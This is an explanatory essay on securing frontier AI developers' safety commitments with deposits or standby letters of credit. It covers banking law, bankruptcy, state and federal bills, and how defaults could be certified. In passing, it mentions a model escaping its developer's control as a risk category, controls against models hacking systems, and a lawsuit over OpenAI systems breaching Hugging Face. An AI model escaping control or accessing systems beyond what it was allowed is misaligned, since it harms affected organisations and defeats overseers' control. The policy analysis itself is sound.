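# Deposits and letters of credit as security for AI developers' safety commitments

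## Safety commitments, and what it means to secure one with money

When a company gives financial security for an AI safety commitment, it puts up money that someone else may take if the company breaks the commitment. The companies are frontier developers, the small group of firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The security can be a deposit or a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay. Regulators in several older industries already require such security. There is no known case of it in frontier AI, so an account of how it would work there has to draw on current law, the companies' existing promises, and some conjecture.

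In a hypothetical case, a developer promises not to release its next model until an outside evaluator has certified two safeguards: a filter that blocks help with biological weapons, and protection for the model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief could use to run a copy. The developer asks its bank to issue a standby letter of credit for $250 million in favour of a trustee, meant to be drawn on only if the developer breaks its promise. Some months later a rival launches a stronger model, and the developer releases its own without the certificate. The trustee sends notice of the breach and waits for the period that the terms allow, but the developer keeps the model on sale. The trustee then presents a signed statement to the bank, which pays the $250 million and recovers it from the developer.

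In banking terms, the developer is the applicant, the bank is the issuer and the trustee is the beneficiary. The release without a certificate is the default, the event that entitles the beneficiary to the money. The waiting time is the cure period, and taking the money is a draw. The bank must pay if the documents comply, and it does not investigate any dispute between the developer and the trustee.

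With a deposit, the developer gives $250 million to the trustee or a regulator at the start and gets it back when the commitment ends, unless there has been a default. Until then, the developer can't use the cash. With a letter of credit, the developer keeps the cash and pays the bank a fee for its promise, and the bank takes on the risk that the developer cannot repay it.

### What the developers have promised

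Developers have made many of their safety commitments in safety frameworks, published documents in which each company explains which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* says in its opening findings that major developers had already made publishing such documents an industry practice voluntarily, but that not every developer published enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public. Where no statute applies, a company can change its voluntary framework unilaterally.

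The safety promise with the most prominent signatories is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. According to the wording in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, each company promises to run "robust internal controls" on the capabilities and alignment of its models. These cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and include controls to keep the models from hacking into systems. Each company also promises to empower an internal team to check that the controls work, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all this. The signatories added that it might make sense, over time, to turn these steps into law. Most of the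 text concerns procedure, and it doesn't specify any capability threshold at which a company will stop or any model that a company will hold back.

Trump called the document "morally binding". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported the next day that the parties had announced no mechanism to enforce it. Asked about bad actors, Trump said the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA would deal with them. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency.

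That omission matters because the best argument that the Joint Commitment has legal force relies on the FTC. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that because the companies made their promises in public, the commission could punish a company that failed to keep them. The policy would then be self-regulation backed by a public enforcer.

Mondaq's *The FTC's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) describes the FTC's three-part test for deception. There must be a representation, omission or practice; it must be likely to mislead a consumer who acts reasonably; and it must be material to the consumer's decision. A developer's promise of controls against hacking might fit this test fairly well when a firm buys an AI coding agent partly because of it. A promise about weapons filters fits less well, since few customers choose a model for them. It is also unclear whether a developer deceives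 anyone if it openly drops a promise before acting against it.

The FTC's current approach gives mixed signs about whether it would enforce a safety promise. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*, describes a "dual approach": the FTC has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do, but still pursues companies for false statements about those capabilities. A broken safety promise is close to a false statement, though it concerns the company's conduct more than the product's abilities. The FTC can also act against unfair practices that deceive nobody. But Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC* that Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, argued in a dissent about two years ago that unfairness requires proof of substantial injury that consumers could not avoid. On that reading, the rule does not cover a release without safeguards that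 has so far hurt no one. Zweifel-Keegan mainly discusses a more recent and broader position, that a company is responsible under consumer protection law for what its autonomous agents do. This helps when an agent causes harm, but does little when a company breaks a promise without causing harm.

The Cato Institute, which likes the document, lists further questions it leaves open: which agency decides whether controls are "robust", whether a clean audit protects a company from lawsuits, and whether the penalty would be financial or a ban from the market. A new developer that never signed the document has no obligations under it.

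### What statutes and bills would do about a broken promise

State law has gone further than the White House document. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came first, and New York and Illinois have since adopted similar schemes modeled on it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the California design, in which companies devise their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies get powers to check the companies' claims.

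New York's version, the RAISE Act, is the clearest on what a breach costs. It covers any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it puts heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework. If it violates that framework, the state's attorney general may sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The same ceilings apply to missing documents, false statements and unreported incidents. The act creates no right for private parties to sue over violations. WXXI News reported in October 2026 that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

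So in New York, developers will be liable to a financial penalty for breaking their frameworks. The maximum for a first violation is low. A company that only just counts as large takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the penalty equals about eighteen hours of its revenue. Developers also keep considerable control over what they have promised. They may change their frameworks, even materially, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within thirty days.

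A bill now in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create a comparable duty nationally. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Large developers would have to comply with their own published frameworks, and an independent auditor would check every year whether they had. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether their precautions were adequate.

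The bill has two levels of sanction. For ordinary violations, including a breach of the framework, a court could impose a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. Either the U.S. Attorney General or a state attorney general who had opted in to receive the developers' reports would bring the case.

The heavier sanction would be for breaking an emergency order. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model if they found an "imminent catastrophic risk", roughly a present or impending risk of more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The Secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, and could skip that step only if the danger left no time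 for it. A provisional order would last at most 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Breaking either would carry a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. On 17 September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that it was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the bill could be part of a combined package eligible for a floor vote in December. If it has not passed when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors must start again. The Act would displace much of the state law described above. Representative Lori Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters.

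Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. On 5 November, Baker Botts described it in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. Developers would test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce, and registered outside evaluators would review them regularly. The government could block a model only for a foreseeable, near-term risk on the same scale as in Obernolte's bill, and only if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. Baker Botts adds that no incident recently disclosed by the leading laboratories has caused damage on that scale.

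### Where security might help

A deposit or letter of credit could be useful in three places, and the case for it is stronger in some than in others.

The simplest case is a promise that has no legal sanction, such as the Joint Commitment, a pledge that falls outside the state laws, or one that the developer could withdraw from its framework next month. Here the security could create a sanction by contract, without a statute. The developer in the invented case agrees in advance that the trustee may draw on the letter of credit if the developer releases the model uncertified. Nobody has to show that a consumer was misled or that the release injured anyone. If the letter of credit itself sets out the commitment, a later rewrite of the framework does not change what the bank owes. But the developer has to volunteer. Companies that signed a document with no enforcement mechanism have shown little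 interest in having one, and a government that wanted security from an unwilling developer would need a law.

Other promises carry a sanction too small or too slow to change a decision. New York's ceilings are clearly too small. The ordinary penalty in the FRONTIER Act is stiffer because it accrues daily, up to $1 million a day for a single continuing violation. But a developer at the "very large" threshold spends on average at least $9 million a day on AI development, and it may see the penalty as a tolerable expense if an early release brings in customers whom a rival would otherwise have won. Security would add little to the emergency penalty, which comes to $10 million a day, or $3.65 billion over a year, and is backed by the threat of prison.

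Penalties are also slow to collect. To collect one for a broken framework, in New York or under Obernolte's bill, an attorney general has to go to court and win, and the developer keeps the money until then. With a security, the beneficiary draws first and the parties argue afterwards about whether it should have. The emergency power would be fast, since an order binds the developer as soon as the Secretary serves it, but it applies only when catastrophe is close. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, asked as one priority for improving it that the government have more tools to push companies to close known gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. As drafted, the verification part of the bill penalizes very large developers mainly for failing to hire the verifier, give it access, or respond and report. It largely leaves to later regulations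 when a developer must carry out a correction. A security that the beneficiary could draw when a developer left a serious, documented gap open past a deadline would be one tool of the kind Fathom asked for, though Fathom did not propose it.

The remaining case, a developer that cannot pay, is a real concern for very large sums and for smaller or newer developers, but hardly arises for a $3 million fine on one of today's leaders. An October 2026 op-ed on the progressive news site Common Dreams relates a New York Times report that Anthropic was preparing to raise more than $100 billion at a valuation near $2 trillion, and a company of that size can easily pay any fine in the laws above. But the same op-ed cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80 per cent of it non-cancellable, so the company would owe over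 $400 billion even if its revenue collapsed. Its prospectus, according to press reports that Duball cites, lists "significant and unpredictable legal claims" among the risks to investors. If a serious accident and a loss of funding came together, a regulator with an unpaid penalty would be one creditor among many, and limited liability would protect the shareholders beyond what they had invested. With a deposit, the money would already be out of the developer's hands, and with a letter of credit, the bank itself would owe it.

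### Securing conduct and compensating victims

The security in the invented case depends on whether the developer keeps its promises, so it doesn't ensure that victims of an AI disaster are compensated. If the developer releases the model without the certificate, the trustee may draw on the security even if the safeguards turn out to have been sound and nobody is harmed. If the developer obtains the certificate and keeps every promise, but a terrorist gets past the filter anyway, there may be thousands of victims and no default. A compensation fund would have to pay those victims, but the trustee could not draw on the security.

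Influencing conduct and compensating victims also require different sums and different recipients. The amount needed to influence conduct has to reflect what the developer gains by breaking its word, while the amount needed for compensation has to reflect victims' losses, which could start at $1 billion under the definitions in both New York's act and Obernolte's bill. Victims can also seek compensation in other ways, including lawsuits. Duball notes a class action against OpenAI in California over an incident in which its systems breached the AI company Hugging Face. That case concerns unlawful access to computers, and a plaintiff there need not rely on a safety promise. Insurance is also mostly a means of compensation.

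As of December 2026, no known law or published proposal requires a frontier developer to back its safety commitments with a deposit or a letter of credit. The FRONTIER Act requires neither of these, nor a bond. Both it and New York's act make large developers register and pay towards the cost of administering the rules, but the government keeps those fees whether or not the developer complies. If passed, the FRONTIER Act might also make it harder for a state to require financial security, because it would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers with respect to risk disclosure, auditing and incident reporting. Financial security is not on that list, but a developer could argue that a compulsory deposit behind its published framework is such an obligation.

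The op-ed on Common Dreams comes closer to the idea than the bills do. Its author wants Congress to delay public share offerings by frontier developers until there is a system of licensing, independent evaluation, liability and "financial backstops". These backstops are insurance and compensation funds "scaled to plausible harms". The op-ed does not mention a sum that a developer would forfeit for breaking a commitment.

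The op-ed also raises an objection that any scheme of this kind has to answer. Insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that money can repair the harm afterwards, and it cannot repair a catastrophe. The op-ed concludes that only licensing, testing before release and the power to halt an activity are adequate. The objection is strong against a compensation fund. It applies less to security for conduct, because the beneficiary can draw on the day the cure period ends, before anyone has been hurt, and because the prospect of losing the money may deter the developer from releasing the model. If the developer releases it anyway, the trustee in the invented case ends up with $250 million, but the uncertified model is still on sale. Taking it off the market would require an order from someone with the power to give one.

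## How a letter of credit and a deposit turn into money

A standby letter of credit involves three separate agreements. In the invented case, the developer's contract with the trustee contains the safety commitment and defines default. In its reimbursement agreement with the bank, the developer promises to repay whatever the bank pays out. The third agreement is the letter itself, which is the bank's promise to the trustee.

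American law on these letters comes mainly from Article 5 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), which every state has adopted, as FindLaw's *Letter of Credit Litigation* notes. The parties can add private banking rules by naming them in the letter. The rules for standbys are the International Standby Practices (ISP98), and the words "subject to ISP98" are enough to include them. The parties can also vary the rules in the letter. ISP98 took effect in January 1999, and IIBLP's *International Standby Practices*, a page from the institute that developed the rules, still lists it as the current version. A United Nations document, UNCITRAL's *International Standby Practices (ISP98)* (2000), reprints the official text.

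### From application to payment

The developer first asks its bank for the letter. The bank will probably treat the request much like a loan application, because it would have to pay $250 million first and collect from the developer afterwards. It may demand collateral and will want the developer to sign the reimbursement agreement before it commits itself. The trustee should check the draft letter word by word, because the trustee's own documents will later have to match it.

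Under ISP98, the letter binds the bank as soon as it leaves the bank's control (rule 2.03), even if the developer never paid the fee (rule 1.06). Unless the letter provides otherwise, the bank can't cancel or amend it without the trustee's consent (rule 1.06), so a developer that regrets its promise can't have the bank withdraw the security.

If the developer defaults and doesn't fix the breach in time, the trustee makes a presentation, meaning it delivers the documents the letter requires. These include at least a demand for payment and, for a letter of this kind, normally a statement of default. If the letter doesn't specify what that statement must contain, rule 4.17 requires only a signed and dated document saying that payment is due because a drawing event described in the letter has occurred. The trustee may claim part of the money and claim more later, unless the letter prohibits it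 (rule 3.08). The contract could therefore set $50 million for a late evaluation and the whole sum for a release without a certificate.

The bank then compares the documents with the letter. New York's version of UCC section 5-108, in the New York State Senate's *Issuer's rights and obligations*, requires the bank to pay if the presentation "appears on its face strictly to comply" with the letter's terms. The bank must decide within a reasonable time, and no later than the end of the seventh business day after it receives the documents. Under ISP98, a notice of refusal counts as timely if the bank gives it within three business days, and is too late after more than seven (rule 5.01).

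Strict compliance can defeat a good claim on a technicality. If a letter sets out the wording of a statement and requires it to be "exact" or "identical", the trustee has to reproduce even its typing errors (rule 4.09). But a bank that refuses has to list its objections in time, and it generally loses any that it leaves out. The trustee can correct the documents and present them again if the letter hasn't expired.

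Once the bank has paid, section 5-108 entitles it to repayment from the developer in immediately available funds, no later than the day it paid. The developer therefore needs $250 million at very short notice, unless the reimbursement agreement gives it longer. ISP98 doesn't require the bank to tell the developer that a presentation has arrived (rule 3.10). Unless one of the other agreements requires notice, the developer might first hear of the draw when the bank asks for repayment.

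### Why every default needs a document

Payment can be this quick because of the independence principle. Under rule 1.06, the bank's duty to pay does not depend on whether it can recover from the developer, whether the developer owes the trustee anything, or what the bank knows about a breach. Under section 5-108, the bank is also not responsible for how the parties perform the underlying contract. The principle dates back to at least 1925, when a New York court held in *Maurice O'Meara Co. v. National Park Bank* that a bank had to pay on conforming documents even if it reasonably doubted the quality of the goods (Flint 2019, *Fraud, Letters of Credit, and the UCC*).

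The same would hold for an AI model. The bank would have to pay on conforming documents even if it had good reason to think that the developer's safeguards work. If the documents don't conform, it may refuse to pay, even if the developer has publicly admitted the breach. A bank has no means of testing whether a filter blocks help with biological weapons, and the letter should not require it to.

The parties therefore have to turn every default into a document that a bank employee can check. Suppose that the letter promised payment "if the developer releases a model with inadequate safeguards" but didn't require a document showing that this had happened. Lawyers call such a condition nondocumentary, and both section 5-108 and rule 4.11 require the bank to disregard it. The developer then loses the protection it would have expected from the condition, because the trustee can collect by demanding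 payment without showing that the safeguards were inadequate. ISP98 makes an exception for facts that the bank can establish from its own records or normal operations. A bank could check whether the developer had paid money into an account there, but not whether it had run a test.

Nobody can present a certificate that doesn't exist, so the letter has to call for a statement that the developer has released the model and that no valid certificate covers it. The trustee could sign that statement alone, which is quick but requires the developer to trust the trustee. Requiring the evaluator's signature as well would add a check, but the trustee could not draw on the letter if the evaluator refused to sign or had gone out of business.

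A developer might want the trustee to obtain a court order, an arbitration award or a finding by a government agency before drawing on the letter of credit. ISP98 makes these documents easy for a bank to check. Under rule 4.19, the bank looks at whether the document appears to come from the right body and has a suitable title, a signature, a date and an official certification. But this requirement would delay payment, because the trustee would have to win its case first, much as an attorney general must under New York's RAISE Act. Requiring the developer's countersignature would be worse. Rule 4.10 advises against this requirement and forbids the bank to waive it, so the developer could block payment of its own penalty by refusing to sign.

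### Fraud as a ground for stopping payment

Fraud is the main exception to the independence principle. ISP98 leaves the subject to the applicable law (rule 1.05), which in the United States means UCC section 5-109. The New York State Senate's *Fraud and forgery* (2014) defines the exception as covering cases where a required document is forged or materially fraudulent, or where payment would help the beneficiary commit a material fraud on the bank or the applicant. The bank can refuse to pay on this ground, but a developer can't rely on it to do so. A bank that refuses wrongly may be sued by the trustee and damage its reputation, so it would usually rather pay and claim reimbursement.

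The developer's other option is to ask a court for an injunction against payment. According to FindLaw's *Fraud and forgery*, the court must find that anyone the order might harm is adequately protected against the loss, which might require the developer to post a bond. The developer must also meet the state's ordinary conditions for an injunction and show that its claim of forgery or material fraud is more likely than not to succeed. It may have only a few days to do this before the bank pays.

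The developer has a good case for an injunction if the trustee has the evaluator's certificate in its files and tells the bank that none exists. Its case is much weaker if the two sides honestly disagree about whether a certificate for the original model also covers a version the developer has since retrained. That is a dispute about what a contract means, and Flint cites a 1920 New York appellate decision for the view that courts shouldn't interfere with payment over a mere breach of contract. Many disputes over safety commitments would probably be of this kind, so injunctions should be rare.

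A developer that loses its money can still sue to get it back. Under section 5-110 (the Texas version is in Public.Law's *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 5.110*), a beneficiary that receives payment warrants to the applicant that there was no fraud or forgery and that the draw didn't violate any agreement between them. If the trustee had no right to draw, the developer can claim for breach of that warranty, but it will recover $250 million only if the trustee still has the money or can raise it.

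### Renewal and the hazardous-waste letter

Banks generally issue standbys for a fixed period, while a safety commitment may have to last for as long as a model is on sale. If a one-year letter ran out, the trustee could lose its security when it was most likely to need it, because a bank that saw the developer's finances getting worse would have good reason not to renew. Under section 5-108, a bank can refuse a demand made after the letter expires, even if its notice of refusal didn't mention expiry. The letter therefore needs to renew automatically, and the trustee needs a right to draw if the bank decides not to renew it, even if the developer has not broken its safety commitment.

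US hazardous-waste law has used a letter with both features for decades. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wants to be sure that money will be available to close a waste site properly, even if its owner has disappeared or gone bankrupt. January 1981 rules required owners to estimate the cost of closing their sites and secure it with a trust fund, a letter of credit or a surety bond (EPA, *Standards Applicable to Owners and Operators of Hazardous Waste Treatment*, 1982).

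EPA's *RCRA Subtitle C Financial Assurance Instrument Fact Sheet* (2015) summarises the provisions on letters of credit in 40 CFR 264.143(d). The letter must be irrevocable, last at least a year and renew automatically. Its wording must match the federal form in section 264.151(d) or an authorised state equivalent. The owner submits the letter with a signed agreement for a standby trust, which will receive the money if the regulator draws on the letter.

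The Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy's *Irrevocable Standby Letter of Credit* (2021) is a state version of the form, with the department's director as beneficiary. To draw on it, the department presents a sight draft (a written order to pay on presentation) and a signed statement that the amount is "payable pursuant to regulations issued under authority of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act". The department doesn't have to name the duty that the owner broke, describe the site or attach evidence. The bank can check the reference number, the wording and the signature, but the statement makes no claim about the site's condition that the bank could question.

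The letter is automatically extended for at least a year at a time unless the bank notifies both the department and the owner by certified mail, at least 120 days before the expiry date, that it won't extend it. The department may then draw any unused portion for 120 days after both have received the notice. If a letter expires on 1 March 2028, the bank has to give notice by 2 November 2027. The owner has to find another bank or another form of security early enough that the regulator still has time to draw if the owner fails. The regulator should not wait until the last day to draw, since it might then be unable to correct a mistake in its documents.

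When the department draws, the bank follows its instructions and pays the money directly into the owner's standby trust. A draw after non-renewal replaces the bank's promise with cash that remains available for the site. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) contains almost the same letter for underground storage tanks, in section 280.99, so EPA evidently found the model worth reusing.

A letter for an AI developer could copy most of this. The trustee might certify that the amount "is payable under the Safety Commitment Agreement of 1 March 2027", and the agreement would define the defaults. A more detailed certificate would give the developer more protection, but it would need a separate version for non-renewal. If the certificate could state only that the developer had released an uncertified model, a trustee whose letter was about to lapse would have to certify something false to draw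 on it, and the developer could accuse the trustee of fraud. The agreement should also require the trustee to hold money from a non-renewal draw as a deposit, and to return it once the developer supplies a new letter or the commitment ends.

An AI developer's letter of credit could also follow different banking rules from the hazardous-waste form, which lets the bank choose between the UCC and the Uniform Customs and Practice, an older set of rules for commercial letters of credit. ISP98 was written for standbys because those older rules never fully suited them, according to the preface in UNCITRAL's reprint. Under ISP98, the bank must disregard the word "evergreen", the trade's term for automatic renewal, unless the context gives it a meaning (rule 1.10). The letter should therefore spell out the dates and notice periods, as the waste form does.

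### Cash and Treasury bills in escrow or trust

An escrow agent or a trustee holds a deposit, so nobody has to persuade a bank to pay. An escrow agent holds the money under a contract and releases it when specified events occur. A trustee legally owns the money but must use it for the purposes of the trust. Many commercial escrow agreements require instructions from both sides, or a final court order, before the agent may release anything. That would suit a safety commitment poorly, because the developer could block a draw by refusing to sign. For a deposit to pay out as quickly as a letter of credit, the holder should have to pay on the beneficiary's signed statement alone.

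It also helps to have one party hold the money and another declare the default. If the trustee in the invented case did both, the developer would lose even the modest check that a bank provides by comparing the trustee's documents with the letter. A separate custodian could provide the same check for a deposit.

The developer could also keep the account in its own name and pledge it to the beneficiary. The beneficiary would then need what the UCC calls control, usually through an agreement in which the account bank promises to follow the beneficiary's instructions without further consent from the developer. The agreement should also bar the developer from withdrawing the money while the pledge lasts, because the beneficiary can have control under the UCC even if the developer is still free to spend the money.

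For a sum this large, the holder would normally buy Treasury bills, which are US government debts that mature within a year, and replace them as they fall due. If they yielded 4 per cent, a $250 million deposit would earn $10 million a year. The developer can reasonably ask for that income, because it has not broken any promise and paying it out leaves the original sum in place. Keeping the income in the fund may make sense if the commitment will last for many years, since the profit from breaking it may also grow. Bill prices move slightly with interest rates, so the contract should set a minimum value for the fund and require the developer to make up any shortfall.

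If the holder needs the beneficiary's signature before it can return the deposit, a slow or hostile beneficiary could tie up $250 million long after the developer has done what it promised. To prevent this, the agreement could set a date on which the holder must return the deposit unless it has received a notice of default. If there is a dispute on that date, the holder could keep the disputed part and return the rest. The developer might also want the right to replace the deposit with a letter of credit for the same amount, which would free its cash without weakening the commitment.

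### If the developer goes bankrupt

A bankruptcy filing in the United States creates an estate, which broadly consists of everything the debtor owned at that moment and would include the developer's ordinary bank balances. The filing also triggers the automatic stay, which stops most creditors from collecting their debts or seizing the estate's property without the court's permission.

A letter of credit largely avoids this problem, because the bank pays with its own money. American courts have generally held that neither the letter nor the payment under it is part of the bankrupt applicant's estate, so the stay doesn't prevent the beneficiary from drawing. The stay does apply to the bank's claim for reimbursement, so the bank has to wait, and it may recover little unless it took collateral. If it did, the developer's other creditors bear much of the cost, since those assets are no longer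 available to them.

The contract can undo part of this advantage if it requires the trustee to send the developer a notice of breach and wait out a cure period before drawing. After a bankruptcy filing, the trustee may need the court's permission even to send the notice, because a demand on the debtor can violate the stay. The parties can reduce that risk by letting the trustee draw without notice if the developer is in bankruptcy and a default has occurred. If a developer gives security for an old obligation shortly before it files, typically within 90 days, the estate may also try to recover the value as a preference, meaning a payment or transfer that unfairly favoured one creditor. The trustee should therefore insist on receiving the security when the developer makes the promise, rather than accepting it later from a company in difficulty.

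A deposit is more exposed than a letter of credit if the developer goes bankrupt, and how exposed depends on its legal form. If the money is in the developer's own account and the beneficiary has only a contractual right to it, the money probably belongs to the estate and the beneficiary is an ordinary creditor. A valid pledge gives the beneficiary a prior claim on the account, but the beneficiary will generally have to ask the court before taking the money. A genuine trust or escrow is stronger, because the estate receives only the developer's right to get the money back if the developer keeps its promise. But the estate may still contest the arrangement, and a cautious holder may refuse to pay anyone until a judge has ruled.

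Unlike a private trustee, a regulator can use the stay's exception for government action to enforce health and safety laws, but the exception doesn't cover collecting a money judgment. It is unclear whether drawing on a forfeited deposit would count as enforcement or as collection.

### If the bank or the custodian fails

A trustee that accepts a letter of credit exchanges the risk that the developer can't pay for the risk that the bank can't. This is usually a good exchange if the bank is large and well capitalised, but an undrawn letter is only a conditional promise. Federal deposit insurance does not normally cover it, and the receiver of a failed bank may be able to repudiate it, which would leave the trustee with a doubtful claim. If the bank's office is closed on the last day for presentation, ISP98 extends the deadline until thirty days after the office reopens (rule 3.14), which helps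 after a storm or a strike but not if the bank never reopens.

The agreement should therefore require the developer to replace the letter promptly if the bank fails or its credit rating drops below a set level. The trustee can also ask for a confirmation. A second bank then adds its own promise to pay, and the trustee can present its documents to that bank (rule 2.01). Or the developer could supply five letters of $50 million each from five banks, so that one bank's failure would endanger a fifth of the security.

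The risk to a deposit if its custodian fails depends on what the custodian holds. Treasury bills that a custodian keeps for its customers remain the customers' property, so if its records are in order, its failure should cause delay more than loss. Cash in a bank account is a loan to the bank. The standard limit on federal deposit insurance is $250,000 per depositor at each bank, or 0.1 per cent of the sum in the invented case, so the holder should keep very little of the deposit in cash. The parties could also combine the two instruments by letting the trustee draw on the letter if the issuing bank's rating falls and the developer doesn't replace the letter in time. The trustee would then already have the money in Treasury bills if the bank later failed.

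## What would count as default

To draw on the security, the trustee must sign a true statement describing the default. This is easy for some safety commitments and nearly impossible for others. Developers promise to do things by a certain date, to follow procedures, to hold back from training or releasing a model, to meet standards that call for judgment and, very occasionally, to prevent a particular outcome. Breaches get harder to certify roughly in that order.

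### From missed deadlines to accidents

A missed deadline is the easiest default to establish. In version 3.0 of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises, "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." In these reports the company assesses the dangers of its models and explains why it is going ahead with them. To prove a breach, the trustee would certify the date of the last report and state that six months had passed without a new one on the company's website. The developer could dispute little except whether some other document counted as a Risk Report.

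A deadline is weaker if the developer decides when it starts. Anthropic promises to publish a discussion of certain models it uses only internally, within 30 days of determining that they could pose significant extra risks. If it never makes that determination, the 30 days never begin. A promise to report an incident within, say, 15 days of discovering it has a similar weakness, because the parties can disagree about when the developer knew enough for the incident to count as discovered.

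To establish default on a commitment to follow a procedure, the trustee has to show that a step did not happen. Anthropic says it will commission an outside review of its compliance "on approximately an annual basis". The trustee could certify that it had received no review since a given date, but the parties would then argue about how much delay "approximately" allows. The secured commitment should specify a number of months instead.

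A developer that carries out the step badly is harder to deal with. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some evaluations in its policy's first year lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought this probably hadn't led it to seriously underestimate the model. A certificate that no evaluation had taken place would have been false, and an expert would have had to certify that the evaluation wasn't good enough. The agreement could list the techniques that every evaluation must use, but such a list would soon be out of date in this field.

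Many frameworks also contain promises to halt deployment or development under certain conditions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation organisation METR, found such conditions for deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks then published, and for development in eight. OpenAI's reads "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" until the company has sufficiently minimised the risks. To prove a breach, the trustee would have to certify at least that the model was on sale and that it had reached the threshold. Anyone can check the first, but the second depends on tests that the developer usually chooses, runs and interprets.

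Those tests don't always give a clear answer, even to a developer that wants one. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, one of its thresholds. It added that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and took more subjective assessments than it would like. A $250 million security would make the problem worse by strengthening a developer's incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, relays this concern as one of the arguments for that year's rewrite of the policy. Under that argument, Anthropic already had such an incentive because crossing a threshold could trigger very costly measures or a pause.

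An agreement could define the threshold as a score on a named test that an outsider runs. xAI's framework has numerical thresholds, but the company says it "may utilize" them. A promise not to train a model is even harder to secure than a promise not to release it, since outsiders may not know about the training.

Some commitments depend entirely on judgement. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will require "a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" and delay as needed to get one. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. A trustee who thought the argument weak could certify only that it disagreed, and the developer would reply that the trustee was not competent to judge. The solution is to name an evaluator in advance and make its written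 approval a condition of release, as in the invented case. The evaluator still has to make a difficult judgement, but it does so before the release, and the trustee only has to certify that the approval is missing.

Developers are most reluctant to promise outcomes. Anthropic expects its protections against biological and chemical misuse to hold up, but writes that "we cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape" in which attackers keep adapting. The companies that signed the White House's voluntary commitments in 2023 also did not guarantee that unreleased model weights would never get out. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) quotes their promise to keep the weights in a suitably secure environment "to reduce the risk of unsanctioned release".

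If a developer promised that nobody would steal its weights, the trustee could certify a theft by attaching a court's finding or the developer's own incident report. The parties would argue about whether the stolen files were complete, or whether a cloud provider was to blame. The developer would also have a reason to hide the theft. It could lose its money despite keeping every other promise, which makes this kind of security resemble a compensation fund.

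### What public evidence can prove

Wang and colleagues assessed whether the 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments between July 2023 and July 2024 had kept them. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the original text, and scored every company on every indicator using what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent, though Apple had signed much later than the others. The members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places.

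Two of the researchers first scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator independently and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6 per cent. The whole team then discussed the rest. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording, and they were still refining their criteria as they scored, so a finished rubric might produce more agreement. But a trustee and a developer with $250 million at stake would probably disagree more often than these colleagues, who had nothing at stake.

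The study's average score for protecting model weights is 17 per cent in the abstract but 22.9 per cent in the results. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which the text lists among eleven companies that scored zero but the table shows with full marks. If a default clause relied on such scores, a similar error could decide who gets the money.

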